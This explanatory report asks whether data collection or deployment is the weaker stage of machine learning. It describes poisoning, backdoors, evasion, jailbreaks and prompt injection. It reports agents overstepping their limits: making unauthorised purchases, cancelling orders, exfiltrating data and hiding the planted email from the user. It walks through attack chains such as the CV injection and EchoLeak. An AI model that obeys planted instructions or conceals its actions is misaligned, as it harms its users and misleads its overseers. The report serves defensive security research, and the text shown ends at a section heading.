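# Data collection or deployment: which stage of machine learning is most vulnerable to attack

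## The two stages, the attacks on each, and what "most vulnerable" can mean

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so an attacker can target it at two stages. Data collection is the gathering and selecting of the material a model learns from, including web text, labels and human feedback. Deployment is the period when the trained model receives inputs from users or outside content. Specialists disagree about which stage is more vulnerable. Some say deployment, because anyone can probe a live system as often as they like. Others say data collection, because a small amount of bad data can pass unnoticed into every system built on it. A third group says the two stages cannot be separated and ranked.

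The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "most vulnerable" means, since a stage can be easy to attack even if a successful attack would do little harm. The vocabulary for separating these questions comes largely from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the type of system, the stage attacked, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They note that the research literature mostly recognises two stages, training and deployment.

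### A spam filter from end to end

Suppose a mail provider wants a model that separates spam from legitimate mail. It first collects several million old messages, each labeled as spam or legitimate. Many of the labels come from users pressing a "report spam" button. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the training loss (a measure of the model's error on those messages) as low as it can. The provider tests the model on messages it held back, then uses it to filter incoming mail. Because spammers change their wording, the provider periodically retrains the model on recent messages and reports. This sequence of collection, training, testing, use and maintenance is the machine-learning lifecycle.

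An outsider can reach the spam filter at several points. Anyone can send mail that the provider later collects, and anyone with an account can press the report button. Tampering with the training code or the parameters usually takes an insider, a supplier or a break-in. Once the filter is live, anyone can send a message and see whether it arrives. The provider also retrains on incoming mail, so that message can become training data a month later. Vassilev and colleagues record several large attacks of this kind on Gmail around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails to shift the spam classifier so that other malicious mail would get past it.

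*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the longer lifecycle of large language models into eight stages. Poisoned material can enter in the first three: data collection, pretraining (the first training, on a very large corpus) and post-training (further training that shapes the model for use). This report counts all three as data collection, because it uses that term for everything a model learns from. Prompting, tool use and maintenance belong to deployment. Packaging the finished model, when someone might swap in tampered parameters, belongs to neither. A retrieval store, the documents that a deployed system searches and adds to the model's input, belongs partly to both.

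### Attacks on what the model learns

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on the subject, distinguishes three kinds of poisoning by which inputs the model gets wrong.

Degrading poisoning damages the model's overall performance. In an early demonstration from 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter. The "spam" they wrote for its training set consisted of long runs of words that occur in legitimate mail. A filter that learns from such messages starts to block real correspondence, and eventually people stop using it. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm, the features it used and the training data.

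Targeted poisoning leaves the filter working for nearly everyone but makes it fail on a few chosen inputs. For example, the filter might send one company's invoices to the spam folder or let one fraudster's letter into the inbox. The attacker does not have to alter those messages when they reach the filter.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first backdoor in 2017, on image classifiers. They added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. In a spam filter, the trigger might be an odd feature of a message's layout. The attacker must then put the same feature into the mail they want to get past the filter, which is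 why Vassilev and colleagues single out backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and later inputs.

An attacker who writes messages but leaves the recipients to label them can mount only a "clean-label" attack, in which other people label the poisoned samples. Such attacks typically need more samples than those in which the attacker also chooses the labels, but it is more realistic to assume that the attacker can't choose them.

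All three kinds share one mathematical form. Write D for the clean training set, P for the attacker's samples, k for the largest number of samples the attacker can get in, θ for the model's parameters and L for the training loss. The problem has two levels:

Attacker: choose P, with |P| ≤ k, to maximise A(θ(P))

Developer: θ(P) is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

A measures how well the finished model serves the attacker's goal. The second line is ordinary training on partly poisoned data, and the attacker influences θ only through P. For degrading poisoning, A is the model's error on clean mail. For targeted poisoning, A is high when the model gives the answer the attacker wants on the chosen messages and still handles other mail correctly, because a visibly broken filter could prompt the developer to inspect it. A backdoor has the same A, with the trigger added to the chosen messages.

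Cinà and colleagues state the attacker's budget as a fraction of the training data, rather than the count used above, along with a set of permitted changes to each sample. The difference matters more as training sets grow. A thousand messages make up 1% of a set of 100,000 but 0.001% of a set of 100 million, so an attack that needs a fixed number of messages can stay easy at a scale where one that needs a fixed fraction is impractical.

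Solving the two-level problem exactly is hard because an attacker can see the effect of a candidate P only after training. Even choosing the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Attackers therefore take shortcuts. They train a stand-in model and hope that what works on it also works on the target, or they stamp a fixed trigger on some samples, which requires no optimisation. These shortcuts have worked better for some goals than for others. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues still thought it unclear whether degrading poisoning could seriously harm deep neural networks under practical conditions.

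### Attacks on the model in use

In an evasion attack the attacker changes an input so that a trained, unaltered model gets it wrong. The altered input is an adversarial example. Spam filters were early victims here too; by 2004 two groups had shown adversarial examples against filters that work by adding up weights for words. The formula has a single level:

Attacker: choose x′, with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, to maximise A(x′, θ), where θ is fixed

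Here x is the original message, x′ is the altered one, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the maximum distance allowed. For images, this limit usually keeps the change too small for people to notice. For spam, the constraint is looser, since the altered message only has to keep its pitch. Some researchers instead look for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer they want.

A toy spam filter shows the difference. It adds up a weight for each word and blocks any message that scores 5 or more. A spammer whose message scores 7 can add five words common in office mail, each with a weight of −0.5, to lower the score to 4.5 and get the message through. The weights haven't changed, so the filter still blocks another sender's spam that scores 7. A poisoner changes the weights. If enough messages full of office words enter the training set labeled "spam", retraining might push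 the weight of those words from −0.5 to +0.5. The filter would then block a colleague's note containing ten of them, because its score would rise from −5 to +5 even though nobody had tampered with the note.

The evader controls one input, after θ is fixed, and sees the result at once. The poisoner controls a small part of the data before θ exists, has to guess at the rest of the data and the training procedure, and may wait months for the result or never learn it, but the poisoner's change applies to every input the model later receives. Feedback is a large part of the evader's advantage. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes to the input move the output fastest. An attacker with only query access, who can send inputs and read the answers, can try variants, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In an adaptive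 attack, the attacker knows the defence, treats it as part of the model, and revises the attack until it succeeds.

Now suppose the provider replaces its filter with a language model that reads each message and also answers the user's questions about the mailbox. This makes two more attacks possible. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a phishing letter. Prompt injection means getting a model to treat attacker-supplied text as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a web page, email or file, so the sender of an email can attack its recipient. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text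 typed into a form runs as a database command. The consequences are worse if the assistant is an agent, a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, browsing or sending messages.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or a goal of it, and they also use "prompt injection" to cover data theft and misuse of tools. Both attacks fit the evasion formula, with θ fixed and only the input changing. The distance cap mostly does not apply, since a jailbreaker has no original message to stay close to.

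Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by direction rather than by stage. They put jailbreaks in the same class as poisoning because both run from data to model. This grouping helps them trace how one attack contributes to another, but it hides the main difference for the present question, which is that poisoning changes the model's parameters and a jailbreak does not.

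In an extraction attack, the attacker queries a model to get information out of it. Model extraction aims to copy the model or learn its internals, and data extraction aims to recover text from its training set. Membership inference, a weaker related attack, establishes only whether a particular record was in the training set. Attackers cannot extract an exact copy of a model, according to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, but a copy that performs about as well is often enough. Researchers once trained a model to imitate Proofpoint's commercial email protection and used what they learned from it to get past the real product. Data extraction involves both stages, because the attacker acts during deployment to recover secrets that entered the training set during data collection.

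### Six senses of "most vulnerable"

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, and a risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. Arguments about the weakest stage tend to shift from vulnerability to risk. "Most vulnerable" can refer to at least six different quantities, and the answer for the spam filter depends on which one is used. The entries below are rough judgements about a typical filter, not measurements.

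| Sense | Reworded spam, at deployment | Poisoned mail, at data collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of access | Anyone with an email account can try | Depends on whether the provider trains on outsiders' mail and reports |
| Chance of success | Low per message, but the sender can retry at once | Uncertain, and each try waits for the next retraining |
| Harm per success | Some unwanted mail in some inboxes | Wrong decisions for every mailbox behind the filter, or for a chosen few |
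| Time until detection | Hours, once recipients complain | Days if the filter gets worse overall; possibly never for a backdoor |
| Cost of repair | A new rule, or some new training examples | Finding the bad samples and training again |
| Frequency of attack | Constant | Rare, as far as anyone knows |

Deployment looks weaker on access, chance of success and frequency, while data collection looks weaker on the other three, at least for the quieter kinds of poisoning. Small changes in design alter even this split. If the provider retrains every night on user reports, access to the two stages is nearly equal, because the same email reaches both. If a spammer finds a rewording that works on any message, the harm from evasion spreads to every mailbox too. Poisoning that degrades the model's performance is fairly easy to notice because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, it shows up in the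 standard performance figures that developers already monitor.

Chance of success causes the most confusion. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test prompts, on which an attack achieves its stated goal. Even at a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once (the chance of failing every time is about 0.00004), while one who makes two attempts has about a 2% chance. Attackers can retry easily at deployment but get few attempts at data collection, so equal success rates at the two stages do not mean equal danger.

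The severity scores used in ordinary security practice are poorly suited to ranking the two stages. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tried four scoring systems on 56 attacks against language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning. The scores barely varied from one attack to the next. The paper concludes that many of the factors in these systems, which were developed for software and networks, do not suit attacks on a model's decisions. The study's method may also explain some of the similarity. Three language models did the scoring, Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked the reasoning, and the final figures were averages rounded to whole units, which tends to reduce differences. A single score also hides the difference between prompt injection, which the paper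 describes as easy and widely applicable, and backdoors, which it describes as harder but capable of lasting damage.

### A working formula

One way to put the six senses on a common scale is expected yearly loss:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

Loss per success is roughly the harm per system per day, times the number of systems affected, times the days until repair, plus the cost of the repair. The number of attempts accounts for ease of access and frequency, and the days until repair account for slow detection.

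This example uses invented figures to show how expected loss behaves. A provider has 10,000 business customers, and a misbehaving filter costs each affected customer $1 a day. Spammers launch 20,000 evasion campaigns a year, of which 5% succeed, and each success affects 100 customers for a day. The 1,000 successes cost $100 each, or $100,000 a year in total. Poisoners try twice a year, also with a 5% chance of success. Each success affects all 10,000 customers for 90 days and costs another $100,000 to clean up, for a total of $1 million. With an average of 0.1 successes a year, the expected annual loss from poisoning is also $100,000. If the provider catches poisoning after nine days instead of 90, that loss falls to $19,000. If instead each successful evasion campaign reaches all 10,000 customers, the annual loss from evasion rises to $10 million.

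The formula has limits that matter for this dispute. A steady nuisance and a rare disaster can have the same average loss, though a hospital might reasonably fear the disaster more. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept because, they say, it depends heavily on the context and the use. The number of attempts also depends on the chance of success, because attackers favour attacks that work. A backdoor causes a loss only when someone plants it at one stage and triggers it at the other, so recording the loss under both stages would count it twice.

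The evidence is also stronger for some terms than for others. Laboratories can measure the chance of success under conditions they choose, and incident reports give some idea of the number of attempts. The number of days until repair is hardest to estimate for the attacks that last longest, because incident records leave out undiscovered backdoors.

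## The case that deployment is the most vulnerable stage

The case that deployment is the most vulnerable stage rests on two terms of the loss formula, the number of attempts and the chance that any one of them succeeds. A live system has to accept input from strangers. A mail assistant would be of little use if it read only mail from approved senders, and a public chatbot answers people its developer has never met. An attacker can see how the system responds, change the input slightly and try again. The developer also has to set the parameters, filters and instructions before an attack arrives, and the attacker can then take as long as they like to look for a gap.

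An attacker at deployment moves second, after the developer has chosen a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bases its test of defences on this advantage. The standard comes from cryptography, where designers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how the system works, and judge it by the strongest attacker it could face. In poisoning, the attacker moves first, and the developer can still inspect the data and throw some of it out before training.

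### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts to reach 95%. A developer who cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the number of attempts needed from about 300 to 3,000, which a script may complete in an afternoon.

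Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, sending one message 300 times amounts to a single attempt. Tasks also differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose an attack never works on half of all tasks and works 2% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts per task will break only about half the tasks. Variation of this kind always makes the simple formula overestimate the attacker's chance of success.

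But attackers can learn from failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model whose first attempts against one defence nearly all failed. It then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that worked. The developer can learn too, and close an abusive account or fix the flaw before the next attempt. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the test report published with the model, OpenAI writes that it will keep running automated attacks after release, and that it reproduces, fixes and retests reported jailbreaks. A developer can see much less of an attack if the attacker practises on a private copy of the model.

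Published figures allow a rough check on the formula. Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public attack contests, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results by number of attempts. VentureBeat took similar figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. The last column shows the formula's result for the single-attempt rate.

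| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but far off at a hundred. On Opus 4.6, eight independent attempts would have succeeded as often as the 200 real ones did. Some targets are evidently much harder than others, and each additional attempt helps less. Still, an attacker who failed more than 80% of the time on the first attempt succeeded in most cases by the last.

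### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The same pattern had already appeared in research on image classifiers. After the first adversarial images, around 2013, researchers proposed defences, and variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. The most effective attacks were short programs that followed the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to each pixel moves the output fastest. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training on adversarial examples that the training process itself kept making harder gave meaningful protection. Even that helped only against the kinds of attack used in training.

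Fourteen researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that research on language models dropped the lesson that a defence should be tested against attacks designed to beat it. Most papers on jailbreak and prompt-injection defences tested them on a fixed list of old attacks, or on a general-purpose attack program that wasn't adjusted to the defence. So the researchers attacked 12 published defences, tailoring each attack to the defence's design.

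The defences work in four ways:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks off the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage optimised to resist jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model further on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text.
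- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while reading the suspect text, and treats failure as a sign of tampering. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear.

Every attack repeatedly proposed a text, scored what the system did with it, and used the best attempts so far to update the next proposal. The attacks differed in who or what carried out these steps. A gradient method calculated which words to swap. A reinforcement-learning method trained a language model to write attacks, with the score as its reward. A search method had a language model mutate the best earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries per task. The fourth method was an online contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The team picked the methods it thought most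 likely to work on each defence and did not run all four on all twelve.

Most of the papers that introduced these defenses reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised most of those rates above 90%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with search-based ones. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one assigned with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

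For prompt injection, the team used 80 test cases from AgentDojo, a suite of simulated office, travel and messaging tasks. These are the results for two of the four models tested:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
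| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

In the first row, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, but the search succeeded three times out of four. A developer who ran only the fixed test would have missed the vulnerability. The successful searches were also short, with the median number of queries to the first success ranging from 13 to 110 across all the models and defences.

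At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the search and the contest covered, while the search succeeded on 69%. That comparison favors people because it treats hundreds of them as one attacker. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best reached 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. The paper reports that contestants beat every challenge, yet the published success rate for a few challenges is 0.0%. A few successes among many submissions would round to 0.0%.

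The study has limits. The attackers had plenty of computing power, the filters' own confidence scores and, for the reinforcement-learning attacks, the relevant pages of each defence's paper. Many outsiders would have less, although the search still beat MELON 76% of the time on one model without being told how MELON works. GPT-5 Mini and PIGuard resisted attack noticeably better than the rest. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test that. They also left out designs that fix an agent's steps before it reads any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios.

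Nasr and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have also broken published defences against poisoning and backdoors. The study's results are therefore strong evidence that deployment is vulnerable, but not that data collection is any less so.

### How planted text becomes an action

Indirect prompt injection carries most of the weight in the current argument, because the attacker needs no access to the system. A technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. Suppose the recruiter's assistant is an agent that can also send invitations. The attack then goes like this:

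1. A candidate hides text in a CV, addressed to the software rather than to any human reader.
2. The recruiter, who can't see the hidden text, asks the assistant to score the applications and invite the best candidates.
3. The assistant calls a tool that opens the CV and returns everything in it.
4. The program around the model joins the developer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the CV into one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.
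5. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, then the next. If the hidden text shifts those predictions enough, the output is a high score or a command to send an invitation.
6. The program carries out the command with the recruiter's permissions. It has no way of telling which part of the sequence gave rise to it.
7. The assistant reports back to the recruiter, quite possibly without mentioning the hidden text.

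People tend to look only at an AI agent's final answer, so an attack that leaves no trace there can do its damage unnoticed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built around this kind of concealment.

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection, which NIST also makes, is dangerous because SQL injection has a cure. A parameterised query sends the command and the data to the database separately, so the database engine can never read the data as a command. Engineers who know this tend to expect a similar fix for language models. David C argues that there may never be one, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no separate place for instructions. Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model to give it less authority, or scan it for suspicious phrases, but none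 of these makes the model process instructions and data separately.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is an older security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. On this view, the worst an injection can do is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and developers should plan for some attacks to get through. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into a large share of websites without protecting them, and he thinks language models are on the same path.

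A language model receives its instructions and untrusted text through the same channel, so nobody can guarantee that prompt injection will fail. Injection could still succeed only rarely. A human clerk reads the boss's instructions and strangers' letters with the same eyes, and a good clerk is rarely fooled. Measurements are needed to determine whether language models are becoming as hard to fool.

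### A month of public attacks on agents

The largest early measurement came from a contest held on Gray Swan's platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with a $171,800 prize pool and sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 leading models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping, healthcare and finance. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and participants elicited every target behaviour.

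That is a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The rates in the paper are higher, averaging 12.7%, partly because Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks through the chat window in 5.7%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, at 36.8% against 4.2%. Participants chose what to attack and how, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the higher rate for indirect injections fits how they work. They arrive in material such as a log file, which gives a model less evidence of an attack than a user's request for something forbidden.

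The organisers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and replayed them against 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on nearly all behaviours for most models, including two that had not been in the contest. Because every attack had already worked on at least one model, the replay measures how well attacks carry over between models more than how hard they are to invent. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. Bigger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

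*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a smaller contest, held over ten days in September 2025, with 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% of the players solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Layers do slow attackers down and stop the less skilled, but a third of the players still got through in ten days, and one success may be enough against a real product.

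### EchoLeak

Both contests used simulated tools and invented data. EchoLeak, an attack that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025, worked on a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's mail and files and answer questions about them. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker needed no account at the victim's company and never interacted with the assistant. Sending one email was enough, provided the victim later asked Copilot a routine work question that led it to retrieve that email.

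Microsoft had several controls in place, and each had a gap. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email was worded as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it pass. When the user asked a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files, followed the email's instructions, and wrote an answer with a web address containing confidential text. A filter meant to strip outside links from answers caught the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one. The user would still have had to click the link, so the researchers presented it as an image, which the user's software tries to load automatically. The browser's security policy blocked images from unknown sites, so they routed the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list, and that service fetched the attacker's address and delivered the data. The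 email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the discovery, and the flaw became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

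Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair if "real-world" means a product in use. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, though, so the case shows only that a stranger could have carried one out. It also fits the deployment argument's premise about access better than its premise about feedback. Anyone could send the email, but the sender would not see Copilot's answers and would learn only whether stolen data arrived. An attacker would probably have wanted to practise on their own subscription first.

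Researchers have found other flaws like it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier one in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user then had to click. In June 2025 researchers reported ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the victim's own monitoring might never have seen it. ShadowLeak was also a demonstration, with no known victims.

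### Attack rates in 2026

Since those contests, the rates for the best models have fallen a long way. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained purely to attack other models. The attacker earned a reward for breaking its opponents, and the opponents earned one for resisting while still finishing their original tasks, so each side forced the other to improve. On a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues had found that humans did better than automated attacks. OpenAI ran the GPT-Red comparison itself. Training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs, so few outsiders could build a similar model yet.

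OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Indirect injections succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two other versions, Terra and Luna. By the 3/p rule, an attacker would need about 6,000 independent attempts to be 95% sure of one success at the direct rate, and about 80 at Sol's indirect rate.

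The 0.05% comes from a test that favored the defender, because GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. An attacker newly trained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better.

Anthropic's figures have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model's safety as an agent improved most against prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a new Gray Swan benchmark the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechFeed gives single-attempt rates of 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. It adds that the new benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced the one from the 2025 contest because Claude models had nearly perfect scores on the older one.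 In spring 2025, ten attempts from that older collection were enough to break most models on nearly every behaviour.

On a pessimistic reading of the NCSC argument, models without a separate channel for instructions will stay easy to fool. The newest models' results on these tests do not fit that reading. It is unclear how far the results generalize, because developers ran most of the tests on their own products, and even a good set of 1,130 stored attacks is the kind of fixed test that misled people about GPT-5 Mini.

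The rates also depend heavily on where the model is working. In a graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with added safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none succeeded in 200 attempts. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. Either the newer model was worse at resisting attacks or the attacker was better, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which. Because a success rate depends on both the model and the attacker, comparisons across reports will often go wrong if they treat it as a property of the model alone.

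The reported success rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Anthropic tested its Chrome browser extension with Opus 4.5 by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. It reported that 8.0% of attacks worked against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be a good deal higher, and is closer to what an individual customer would want to know.

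Many systems run on weaker models than these. In the Gray Swan test where Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 63% after 100 attempts, rates were as high as 92% among its rivals, which included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

### Whether the damage ends with the session

People who think data collection is the weaker stage can accept nearly all of this and still object that attacks at deployment are small. A jailbreak changes one conversation but not the model's parameters, so the next user gets the normal model and the attack ends when the session closes. A poisoned model, by contrast, misbehaves for everyone who has a copy until somebody notices and retrains it. In terms of the loss formula, deployment attacks happen often, but each affects few systems for a short time.

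For a chatbot with no tools, the objection is mostly right. The attacker gets text the developer did not want to provide, but the attack doesn't change anyone else's session or do lasting damage to the system. The text can still do harm later if it is dangerous enough.

Agents are different because they have permission to act, and the effects of actions such as sending an email or deleting a file remain after the session ends. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulated copy to practise on, then let it attack the real one. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. The stakes were trivial, but a similar attack on an agent with access to a company's payments or medical records could do far more harm. The planted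 text can also outlast the session. A malicious email stays in the mailbox until someone deletes it, and an assistant may retrieve it again.

The other answer to the objection is that attackers can reuse successful attacks. Zou and colleagues found groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded across several behaviours and models. One was a template with a blank for the harmful request. With only the blank changed, it worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from a different company. If thousands of businesses build on the same model, an attack that works against one of them has a fair chance of working against the others.

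An attacker can reuse one injection against many systems. If an attacker sends an injection to a million mail assistants and the success rate is 0.05%, the expected number of successes is 500. But copies of a single text are not independent attempts, and if the assistants are all alike, the same text might work on most of them or on none. A sensible attacker therefore makes repeated attempts in private, as GPT-Red did with its simulated vending machine, and sends out only the text that worked. Reusing that text gives a deployment attack the scale that the objection attributes only to poisoning.

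The advantage of that scale is limited, because an email that arrives in a million mailboxes is easier to spot than one that arrives in ten, and one repair can protect every customer at once when the product runs on the provider's servers. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak that way, without any action by its customers. The organisation that runs an agent can also limit what an injection achieves by restricting what the agent can access and do. If an assistant reads strangers' mail but can only write summaries, planted text might produce a misleading summary, where the same text would have led an agent with payment access to make a payment.

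## The case that data collection is the most vulnerable stage

The case for data collection rests on the other part of the loss formula, the loss per success. A poisoner may get only one attempt and never learn whether it worked, but one success could affect every system built on the model, for as long as people use it. Nobody can read all of a modern training corpus, and an attacker needs to add very little to it. What the model learns from the addition is mixed with everything else in its parameters, so the developer can't delete it as a mail provider would delete a malicious email. Companies that build products on the model also take on the flaw.

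Few people dispute that training data is too large for anyone to read in full. The largest model in the first study below trained on 260 billion tokens, and it was small by commercial standards. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need some 6,500 working years to read that much text. Spot checks don't help much. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus holds 260 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of 250 poisoned ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes web-scale corpora as the hardest to vet and says a poisoned model may have to be retrained from scratch. Developers do filter the text with programs, so poisoned documents also have to get past those filters.

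### 250 documents in 72 models

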